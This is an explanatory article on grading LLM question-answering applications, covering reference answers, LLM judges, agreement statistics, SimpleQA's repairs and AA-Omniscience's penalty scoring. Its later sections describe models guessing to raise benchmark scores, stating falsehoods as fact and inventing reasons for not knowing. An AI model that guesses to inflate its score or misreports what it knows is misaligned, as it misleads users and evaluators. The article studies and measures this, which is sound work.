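# Evaluating question-answering applications built on language models: reference answers, graders and how they fail

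## What is being graded, and by what

A question-answering application takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer written by a large language model (LLM), a program trained to produce text. Companies use these applications for customer support and for searching their own documents, and similar tools exist in law and medicine. Many use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a component called the retriever selects relevant documents or passages and the language model writes its answer from them. To evaluate an application, its developers collect questions, run them through it and mark the answers. Marking is difficult because the same fact can be worded in many ways and the answer key can contain mistakes. With hundreds or thousands of answers to mark, developers usually use a program, which also makes mistakes.

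### From a question to a score

A customer might ask a software company's help assistant whether the Business plan includes single sign-on (SSO), which lets staff use one login for many programs.

Before any question arrives, the company cuts its help pages into short passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The retriever turns the question into a vector too and returns the passages nearest to it. Many systems also run a keyword search. The application then puts the question and the passages into one prompt, and the language model writes the candidate answer, the answer under test. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, uses this same question to show what can go wrong. The retriever returns a line that lists the plan's features as shared workspaces and priority support, and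 the model replies that SSO is included, which nothing in the passage supports. The model has answered from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it retains from training.

A real assistant has the same parts in larger numbers. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses more than 30,000 documents to answer questions from physicists on ATLAS, a CERN experiment with about 6,000 members. It searches passages of 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives the model the whole 1,024-token section around each passage it finds. By default, the retriever takes four passages by meaning and three by keyword from each of five documentation sources.

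To mark the help assistant's reply, the company needs a reference answer, the answer that the evaluation treats as correct. Somebody who knows the product can write it. Egan and colleagues had a language model write most of theirs. They gave the model a passage from the documentation and told it to play a certain kind of user, such as an early-career student. The model then wrote a realistic question that the passage answers and a reference answer based only on that passage. They took others from solved threads on the collaboration's help forum, where people had written both the question and the answer. Some questions have no answer in the documents. Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAG-TESTER* that the expected response to these is generally an abstention, in which the assistant admits that it lacks the information.

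The grader is whatever assigns the mark. In the ATLAS benchmark, it is another language model, which receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns a single verdict of correct or incorrect. The application's score is the share of answers the grader marks correct, so an application with 205 of 250 answers marked correct scores 82%.

That percentage is uncertain even with a perfect grader. The same model can answer the same question differently on different runs, which is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several trials per question. Small changes are also hard to detect with a small test set. Commey suggests 400 to 600 questions per version of the application to detect a difference of five percentage points. That is about right for an application that already answers 90% of questions correctly, but the standard calculation gives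 nearly 1,600 for one that answers about half correctly.

### What end-to-end evaluation catches

End-to-end evaluation judges only the final answer the user receives, and is the usual place to begin. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives the example of a hospital application that summarises medical reports and recommends a schedule of follow-up checks. The default test compares the final recommendation, and the key facts extracted from the reports, with a human expert's reference answers, which is how Changi General Hospital started.

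The alternative is to test components one at a time. Developers check whether the retriever returned the right document, and separately whether the model answers well when given good passages. Both checks can pass while the application fails. Suppose the help assistant's pricing page is a table with the plans' names in the top row, and the program that cuts pages into passages separates that row from the rest. The retriever passes its check because its top result is still a passage from the right page. The language model passed its test on clean text. Together they produce an answer that attributes an Enterprise plan feature to the Business plan. Maiztegui and colleagues list other faults of this sort: the application truncates the passages to fit the prompt or arranges them badly, or the model ignores the relevant one.

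An end-to-end test catches all of these if some question in the test set triggers them, but it does not locate them. The developers learn that the answer about SSO was wrong and still have to find out why, so Commey recommends running both kinds of test. The final answer can also be right by luck. If the retriever returns a useless passage and the model happens to answer correctly from parametric knowledge, the end-to-end test records a success. That customer is well served, but the retriever is still broken, and the next question may be about a feature the company launched after the model's training ended.

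### Matching the reference, being true, being supported

People often use "correct" to mean three different things about an answer: that it matches the reference answer, that it is true, or that the retrieved text supports it.

In one version of the help assistant example, the company added SSO to the Business plan in March. The reference answer, written in January, is "No, only the Enterprise plan has it." An old help page still lists SSO as Enterprise-only, the current pricing page includes it in the Business plan, and a page of plan features doesn't mention it.

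| Page the retriever returned | Candidate answer | Matches the reference? | True? | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old help page | No, only Enterprise | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pricing page | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Features page | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Features page | No, only Enterprise | Yes | No | No |

A grader that compares answers with the January reference will approve both false answers and fail both true ones. Correcting the reference reverses the matching entry in every row of the table and changes nothing else. For a yes-or-no question with an up-to-date reference, an answer matches exactly when it is true, which is the whole case for grading against references. With longer answers, matching is a less reliable sign of truth, because an answer can add something true that the reference leaves out.

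Stale documents are common. The largest body of ATLAS documentation is a wiki of over 35,000 pages, and Egan and colleagues report that much of it is outdated because authors move on and seldom revise or retire their pages. They kept only pages modified in the preceding five years. This helps, but a recently edited page can still be wrong, and a reference answer based only on that page will repeat the error. An assistant that paraphrases the page faithfully will then match the reference and agree with its source while giving the physicist wrong information.

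Faithfulness measures support as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text backs up. In Commey's example, an answer about the side effects of aspirin makes four claims, and the retrieved passage contains three of them: stomach irritation, bleeding, and kidney trouble at high doses. The fourth, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, is true but absent from the passage, so faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, so a false claim copied from a bad source would have raised the figure.

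Some evaluations score the properties on separate scales. *RAGentA* (2025), which follows the automatic grader of a competition for RAG systems, scores correctness from −1 to 2 and faithfulness from −1 to 1. Its correctness score partly measures relevance, the portion of the answer that addresses the question, whether or not the content is factually right.

### The families of grader

String rules are the oldest graders and the cheapest to run. Exact match accepts a candidate answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, so it rejects "Yes, since March" when the reference is "Yes". Token-level F1 is less strict. It measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of the share of the candidate's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the candidate. The answer "SSO is not included in the Business plan"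 contradicts the reference "SSO is included in the Business plan" but scores 0.93 out of 1. Maiztegui and colleagues consider both rules usable for short, constrained answers and poor for free text.

A trained equivalence classifier is a model, usually a small one, that predicts whether two answers mean the same thing. It learns to do this from pairs of answers that people have labeled. It tolerates rewording better than a string rule, but it may do badly on kinds of answer missing from its training pairs.

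An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers. A reference-based judge receives the reference answer and checks whether the candidate agrees with it. A reference-free judge receives no reference, so it must work out the right answer itself or, if the prompt includes the retrieved passages, check the candidate against those. Comparing two sentences takes much less knowledge than answering the question. Either kind of judge can also use a rubric, a written list of criteria, when answers are long.

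People can also grade answers. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) call expert human graders the gold standard but note that they are slow and expensive. Commey roughly estimates that a thousand human grades cost more than $1,000 and take several days, a thousand grades from an LLM judge cost $10 to $50 and take some hours, and a thousand exact-match checks cost about a cent. Human graders also disagree with each other, often because the question was unclear. Anthropic's criterion for a good test item is that two experts working independently would reach the same verdict on it.

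Because an LLM judge costs less than human graders, it tends to mark the whole test set while people mark a sample. Comparing their marks on that sample shows how far to trust the judge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments, recommends that evaluators validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

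### Measuring the grader

A grader can go wrong in two directions. In a false acceptance it marks a wrong answer correct, and in a false rejection it marks a correct answer wrong. Suppose a careful person has marked 100 of the help assistant's answers and found 80 correct and 20 wrong, and an LLM judge marks the same 100:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct answers | 76 | 4 (false rejections) |
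| 20 wrong answers | 8 (false acceptances) | 12 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 76/80, or 95%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 12/20, or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by these two rates and shows that an imperfect judge generally gives a biased raw score. Here the raw score is 84%, while the application's true accuracy is 80%. The judge marks twelve answers incorrectly, but the score is off by only four points because the four correct answers it rejects partly offset the eight wrong answers it accepts.

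Summarizing a grader's performance by raw agreement, as in "the judge agrees with the human 88% of the time", can be badly misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct and the grader accepts all 100 without reading them. It agrees with the human on 90% of the answers and has a sensitivity of 100%, but its specificity is zero because it accepts all 10 incorrect answers.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce:

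$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_o$ is the observed agreement. $A_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader assigned its marks at random, keeping its own overall proportions of "correct" and "wrong". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. For the grader that accepts everything, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 1 for "correct" plus 0.1 × 0 for "wrong", or 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. For the judge in the table, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.704, and kappa is about 0.59.

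Scott's pi uses the same formula as kappa but computes $A_e$ from the two graders' pooled proportions, which gives the accept-everything grader a score of −0.05. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) derive both measures and show that pi never exceeds kappa and equals it when the graders' proportions are identical.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on what share of the answers is correct, and this matters more as applications improve. If the judge from the table, with the same 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, grades 400 answers of which 380 are correct, it will accept 361 of those and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Agreement with the human rises from 88% to 93% while kappa falls from 0.59 to 0.44, although the judge has not changed. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* discusses this effect as the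 "kappa paradox", in which kappa can be low or even negative when observed and chance agreement are both high. Fixed thresholds are therefore of limited use. Commey gives 0.6 as the common mark of substantial agreement, and Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as the accepted one in their field, but neither is very informative without the share of correct answers. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that share directly, though they can still shift if the new answers are harder to grade.

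None of these measures can reveal when both graders make the same mistake. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and agree on a false account. Similarly, if a person and an LLM judge both grade the help assistant against the January reference, they will agree that "Yes" is wrong, even though it was the right answer for the customer who asked about SSO.

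## SimpleQA: writing reference answers and instructing the grader

The help assistant's January reference answer about SSO was out of date. The answer key for SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in October 2024, had several other kinds of error. OpenAI took more care over its key than most teams will, estimated how many mistakes remained, and published the full instructions it gave the grader. In September 2025, Google researchers corrected the key and the instructions, and recorded how one model's score changed at each step.

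The answers in SimpleQA are a few words long. For example, the reference answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno. The model answers from what it learned in training, without a retriever, so SimpleQA doesn't test a complete application. But writing a reference answer and comparing the model's answer with it is the same task in a complete application.

### How OpenAI built the key

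*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules for the question writers, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" breaks this rule because Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin are both correct, so the writer had to ask "which city" or "which company". Writers also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

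The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season. Writers could not add "as of 2023", because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the questions contrived. Writers also had to link to a web page that supported the answer.

OpenAI wanted hard questions, so each writer looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. This filter easily lets through questions where the writer's own answer is mistaken, because a model that answers correctly then looks wrong.

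OpenAI then prompted ChatGPT to flag questions that broke the rules, for example by omitting units, so that the writers could revise them. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether the question had a single answer that would not change over time. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second trainer judged that it had no such answer. It also dropped any question whose sources all came from one website.

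### What a third trainer found

To estimate how many mistakes remained, Wei and colleagues drew 1,000 finished questions at random and had a third trainer answer them. The grader, another prompted ChatGPT model, marked 56 of these answers wrong, and the researchers read all 56. In 15 cases, the grader had wrongly rejected the answer. In seven, the trainer had answered only part of the question, for example giving a year when it asked for a month and year, and in six, the trainer had contradicted the source they cited. In the other 28, the question or its reference answer was at fault. These 28 are 2.8% of the sample, which Wei and colleagues round to an error rate of about 3%, or about 120 questions in the full set.

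The most common fault was ambiguity. One question about the distance between two cities, for example, didn't specify driving or flying distance. For other questions, reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Some questions had more than one right answer despite the checks. The Pacific National Exhibition, a fair in Vancouver, showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015, so a model that gives one year is marked wrong if the reference answer includes only the other.

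The 3% estimate is probably too low. It assumes the grader made no false acceptances among the 944 answers it passed. It also excludes any mistake that all three trainers copied from the same source, and Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Requiring a second website helps less if that website took its facts from Wikipedia.

On the same assumption, 959 of the third trainer's answers matched the reference and the grader accepted 944 of them, a sensitivity of 98.4%. Despite this good sensitivity, the 15 false rejections made up more than a quarter of the "incorrect" marks, because nearly all the trainer's answers were right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, answered only 38% of the questions correctly. At the same sensitivity, about one in a hundred of the "incorrect" marks it received would be a false rejection. As an application improves, faults in the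 grader or the key account for a larger share of its recorded failures, so reading those failures becomes more worthwhile.

### Three marks and the rules behind them

OpenAI's grader is a reference-based judge that returns one of three marks. "Correct" means that the candidate contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. "Incorrect" means that part of the candidate contradicts the reference answer, even if the candidate hedges. "Not attempted" means that the candidate leaves out some or all of the reference answer without contradicting it, as when it abstains.

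Wei and colleagues illustrate the marks with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names him and adds the minutes of his goals is correct. An answer that names Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if the model says it isn't sure about van Dijk. Telling the user to look it up online counts as not attempted.

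Most of the prompt consists of examples like these, and many of them lead the grader to accept correct answers that a string rule would reject. If the reference is "San Francisco, California" and the question asks for a city, "San Francisco" is enough. "Michelle" is enough when the question asks for the name of Barack Obama's wife. If the reference gives both the number and the title of a television episode, either is enough. The grader should also accept a misspelled name when it is clearly the same name.

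The rule for numbers works less well. It requires a candidate answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. With "120k" as the reference, 124k and 115k are correct, 113k is incorrect, and "around 100k" is not attempted. The rule's strictness therefore depends on how the writer happened to write the number. A reference of "120k" allows an error of several thousand either way, while "8,282" allows none. Another example in the prompt contradicts the rule by counting "1.75" as correct when the reference is 1.73 m.

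OpenAI did not formally study how well this grader performs. Wei and colleagues read 300 responses, 100 for each mark, and disagreed with the grader on two. In *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) adapted the same prompt for a test whose questions bring up conflicting or unhelpful web pages. Two of them marked 100 answers by hand, and their agreed marks matched the grader's on 98. Both results are encouraging, but the samples are small: two disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate from about 0.5% to 7%.

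### How Google repaired the questions

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions. They had found it partly wrong and also repetitive, with 119 questions asking for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. At each step they recorded the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a figure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

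| Step | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow each source page only once | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Drop questions too close in meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions too close in wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
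| Resolve conflicting sources for non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources for numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Write acceptable ranges into numeric references | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop questions that all the leading models solve | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the questions that Haas and colleagues removed were cut for reasons unrelated to wrong answers. To find the faulty questions, they compared the original source pages with what several search-equipped models found. They corrected some reference answers and removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers. When the answer was a number, they removed the question if the sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5%.

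These two steps removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, which is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a question can have conflicting sources and still have a defensible reference answer. Selection probably explains part of the gap too. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions in the earlier steps, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed, and good models all fail a question whose reference answer is wrong. A team that builds its test set from its application's past failures will collect wrong reference answers in the same way.

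In the row where the number of questions stays the same, adding acceptable ranges to the numeric reference answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4. The model attempts nearly every question, so this means roughly 20 answers were graded right instead of wrong. The gain was measured on only one model, but it is large for a change to the answer key, since OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 differ by 0.4 points on the finished test.

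### How Google repaired the grader

Haas and colleagues also looked for answers that the grader could not mark reliably. They collected responses from several models and had the grader mark each one ten times with OpenAI's prompt, at a setting that makes its output much more random than usual. Then they read the responses whose ten marks disagreed most. Any team with an LLM judge can use this method to find weak spots in its prompt with little effort. The method finds only unstable marks, so it misses answers that the grader marks wrongly all ten times, and a team still needs a sample of human marks.

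Four kinds of answer caused most of the trouble:

- A correct answer with additions. Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model named the right man, Sri Prakasa, and added that he stayed in office until 1950.
- A number that is nearly right. The reference for how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify is 200, and a model worked out 180 from a rate of three per minute.
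- A claim that the information is missing. Asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer, a model replied that it had found no such player and suggested reasons why.
- A soft refusal. A model said that the series *Severance* never states exactly how long a character worked in his department, though he had clearly been there a long time. The reference is seven years.

For the first kind, the new prompt tells the grader to judge only the part of the response that directly answers the question and to ignore additions that don't contradict the reference.

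Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges to numeric reference answers so that the grader no longer has to decide how close an answer must be. The reference for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 was 8,282 and now includes a range from 8,199 to 8,365. A model's answer of 8,333, which was incorrect under the old rule, is now correct. Counts up to 50 generally have to match exactly. Quantities from 51 to 10,000 get a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. Of 201 numeric references, 89 fell in the exact group, 84 in the 1% group and 12 in the 5% group. The other 16 were codes or errors, for which a margin makes no sense.

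Ranges can be too wide. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and a model's answer differed from the reference of 2,111,578 by 46. Rejecting that answer seems too strict, but the new range of 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 would also accept an answer that is off by 100,000. A tolerance reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances, and the right width depends on what the user will do with the number.

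The rule for hedged answers changed too. Under Google's new prompt, if a response mentions several candidates but commits to one, the grader marks that one. If it never commits, the grader marks it "not attempted". OpenAI's prompt includes an example answer that gives three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters, one of them right, and labels it "incorrect", while Google's prompt labels the same answer "not attempted". Haas and colleagues wanted to ensure that a model gains nothing by listing guesses.

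They also added examples of polite non-answers, so that the grader would treat "I cannot find any information" as not attempted. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, a Korean test of the same design, thought the "not attempted" mark was already too easy to get. They mark a response incorrect if it invents a reason for not knowing, such as claiming that no clear records exist when they do, if it is about the wrong person, or if it is gibberish. On one model's output, their stricter prompt raised the grader's agreement with human experts on which answers were incorrect and which were not attempted from 75% to 98%. This is evidence that the grader follows the stricter rule, but not that the rule is right.

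Ko and colleagues' position is the better one for a help assistant. A customer who reads "I couldn't find that in the documentation" will look for the answer elsewhere, but "The Business plan has no such feature" may lose the company a sale. If that second answer is false, a grader should not count it as an abstention.

### Scores since then

In the September 2025 paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score on the finished test, 55.6. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models answered without tools. Haas and colleagues found that models that can search score almost perfectly, so a high score is weak evidence that an application built on retrieval works well.

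Later scores also need care because not all of them use the F-score. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page reporting the research group's own runs of the test, gives plain accuracy instead. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so plain accuracy partly measured willingness to guess. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling every model that a wrong guess carries no penalty. Refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI retired the scores measured without this instruction. It also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the questions in training.

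### Writing references for one's own application

OpenAI dealt with ambiguity mostly by rewriting the question. The developers of a help assistant can't do that, because customers will go on asking "how many people can use it?" without naming a plan. Nor can they leave out everything that changes, since prices and features are what customers ask about. The details that SimpleQA puts in the question have to go into the reference instead. For the help assistant, that might look like this:

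| Detail | Customer's question | Reference as first written | Reference a grader can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How many people can use it? | 50 | 50 on the Business plan, which this customer has |
| Date | When did you add SSO? | March | March 2026 on the Business plan; the day is optional |
| Units | What's the upload limit? | 2 | 2 GB per file; 2,000 MB is also correct |
| Tolerance | How long does an export take? | 10 minutes | About 10 minutes; accept anything from 5 to 15 |
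| Alternatives | How do I reset my password? | From the login page | From the login page or from account settings; either is enough |
| Recheck | Does the Business plan include SSO? | Yes | Yes; last changed March 2026; source is the pricing page; check again in June |

The right tolerance depends on the question, and Google's percentages are a poor default for a business. It doesn't matter if an export takes 12 minutes when the reference answer is 10, but a price that is off by 5% is wrong.

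When a question has several right answers, the reference has to specify whether the candidate must give one or all of them. One of Ko and colleagues' questions was what the white background of the South Korean flag symbolizes. It stands for brightness, purity and the national spirit, so they changed the question to ask for all three. They allowed a list of acceptable answers only if it was complete and would stay complete, because the grader would mark a correct answer wrong if it was missing from the list.

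OpenAI's use of a second trainer is worth copying even for a small test set. A colleague answers each question from the documentation without seeing the reference, then compares answers with the question's writer. If the answers differ, the question is ambiguous, the documentation contradicts itself, or one of them made a mistake, and it is better to find out before the grader starts marking good answers wrong. Teams should expect to discard a good share of the questions they write. Ko and colleagues started with 1,501 questions and kept 938 after a cross-check by other annotators and a review by experts. Pham and colleagues spent more than an hour on each of their much harder questions.

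Pham and colleagues have the most useful scheme for answers that change. They label each question by how fast its answer changes: never, over several years, or typically within a year. About a quarter of their questions are in the fastest group. They also record the year each answer last changed and the date of its next review. If an answer depends on recent facts, the writer has to cite a regularly updated source. They leave out questions whose answers change too often. A support team will have to keep some of those, and can recheck the answers when someone edits the source page instead of on a set date.

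Pham and colleagues release their test in numbered versions, and an internal answer key needs version numbers just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.9 points when only the numeric references changed. A team that corrected its key and updated its application in the same week could easily attribute such a gain to the update. If the team keeps the old application's answers, it can grade them again with the new key and compare the two versions of the application fairly.

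## AA-Omniscience: scoring wrong answers and refusals

SimpleQA's grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, but evaluators must still decide how to score the last two. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, gives both zero, although a wrong answer can harm a customer much more than an abstention.

Accuracy also rewards guessing, because a guess has some chance of scoring a point while abstaining always scores zero. AA-Omniscience, a test that the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

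### How sure a model must be before a guess pays

Wei and colleagues summarize SimpleQA results with the F-score, which takes some account of wrong answers. Let *c* be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *a* the share it attempts, so that *c/a* is the share of its attempts that are correct. The F-score is the harmonic mean of *c* and *c/a*:

$$F = \frac{2 \cdot c \cdot (c/a)}{c + c/a} = \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

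A wrong answer raises *a* and leaves *c* unchanged, so it lowers the score, but only a little. Suppose a model has declined one of *N* questions and now guesses instead, with a chance *q* of being right. Its *a* rises by 1/*N* either way, and its *c* rises by *q*/*N* on average. The guess raises the expected F-score if

$$\frac{2(c+q/N)}{1+a+1/N} > \frac{2c}{1+a}$$

Multiplying out leaves *q*(1 + *a*) > *c*, so the guess pays whenever *q* is greater than *c*/(1 + *a*), which is F/2.

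Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem, show that guessing always raises a model's expected F-score when the model is more than 50% sure of its answer. The exact threshold is half the model's F-score, which is usually well below 50% and is lowest for the worst models. A model with an F-score of 35% gains from any guess with a better than 17.5% chance of being right.

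A fixed penalty removes this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*p*. An attempt is then worth *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

With *p* = 1 the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, with *p* = 3 more than 75%, and with *p* = 9 more than 90%. This threshold doesn't depend on how the model does on the other questions. But somebody has to choose *p*, and the choice can change which model ranks first.

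Two models from SimpleQA's original results show this. These are 2024 figures, used here only for the arithmetic:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Score at *p* = 1 | Score at *p* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

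GPT-4o leads on accuracy and on the F-score because it attempted nearly every question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes it once *p* exceeds about 0.38, so even a fairly mild penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. At *p* = 1, a model that never answers scores higher than both.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also have raised its F-score by guessing, even if most of its guesses were wrong. If it had guessed on the 35% of questions it declined and got a fifth of them right, it would have added 7 percentage points of correct answers and 28 of wrong ones. Its F-score would have risen from 35.0 to 35.9, while its score at *p* = 1 would have dropped from −7.2 to −28.2.

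### How AA-Omniscience keeps score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics from law, health, business, software and other fields. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models answer without search. The instructions tell them to say when they don't know, because this is better than a wrong answer, but do not state how large the penalty for a wrong answer is.

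An LLM judge compares each answer with the reference and gives one of four marks. The additional mark, "partially correct", is for an accurate answer at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the reference is 24.8. If *c*, *m*, *w* and *n* are the shares of answers marked correct, partially correct, wrong and not attempted, the three published measures are:

$$\text{Accuracy} = c$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\,(c - w)$$

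$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{m + w + n}$$

The index is the penalty score with *p* = 1, and a partially correct answer scores zero. A "hallucination" is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

In the first results, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%, so their index scores come to about −10 and 0. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower accuracy, 36%, but its hallucination rate was 48%, and it came first with a score of 4.8. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing all of them would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36. They suggest that a later version could use *p* = 0.5, which would lower the required confidence from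 50% to 33%.

Artificial Analysis kept *p* = 1 but replaced many of the questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, leaves out those that had become too easy, and isn't comparable with the first version. The index is now called the Net Score.

### Reading the rates for autumn 2026

The leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, also at maximum effort. Its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, both at high effort.

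The 59% is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, mistakenly defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives the older Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to 142% of the questions. With the right denominator, the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the index of 13 that the article also reports.

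The same arithmetic recovers the accuracy behind a published Net Score. If *h* is the hallucination rate, then

$$c = \frac{\text{Net Score}/100 + h}{1 + h}$$

Gemini 4 Carbon's Net Score is 54, so it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5, with a Net Score of 48, answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus gave more correct answers, but Carbon was better at declining to answer when it would have been wrong. Which model is preferable again depends on *p*, and their order changes at about *p* = 0.5. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three models by Net Score. The third-highest score is 46, so Argon's accuracy can't be much above 48%. GPT-6.2 Astra is the most likely of these four models to guess, and its accuracy is second only to Claude Fable 5.2's.

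A low rate by itself is therefore weak evidence of a good model, since a program that replies "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose the help assistant answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. The company then adds the missing help pages, and the assistant correctly answers 30 of the questions it used to decline. It still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate is now 10/20, or 50%. A company comparing versions of one application should compare wrong answers as a share of all questions, which stayed at 10% in this example.

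### Does right-or-wrong grading teach models to guess?

In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual scoring also shapes the models, because developers tune them to do well on well-known benchmarks, most of which mark answers only right or wrong. Suppose two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The guesser can't score lower and will usually score higher, so developers who choose by score will keep it. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh them. They also want the instructions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can work out how sure it needs to be before answering.

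Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, accepts the argument for factual questions but makes an exception for work such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. The exception seems right when a failed attempt is easy to detect, as it often is when a program can be run. But a customer usually can't tell that an answer about SSO is false.

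The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much it explains. Models do respond to the scoring they are told about. Refusals on SimpleQA Verified almost disappeared when Epoch AI told the models that wrong guesses carried no penalty. But this shows the effect of an instruction and is little evidence of what happened in training. The spread from 4% to 59% also suggests that benchmarks are only part of the explanation, since all these developers face much the same public benchmarks.

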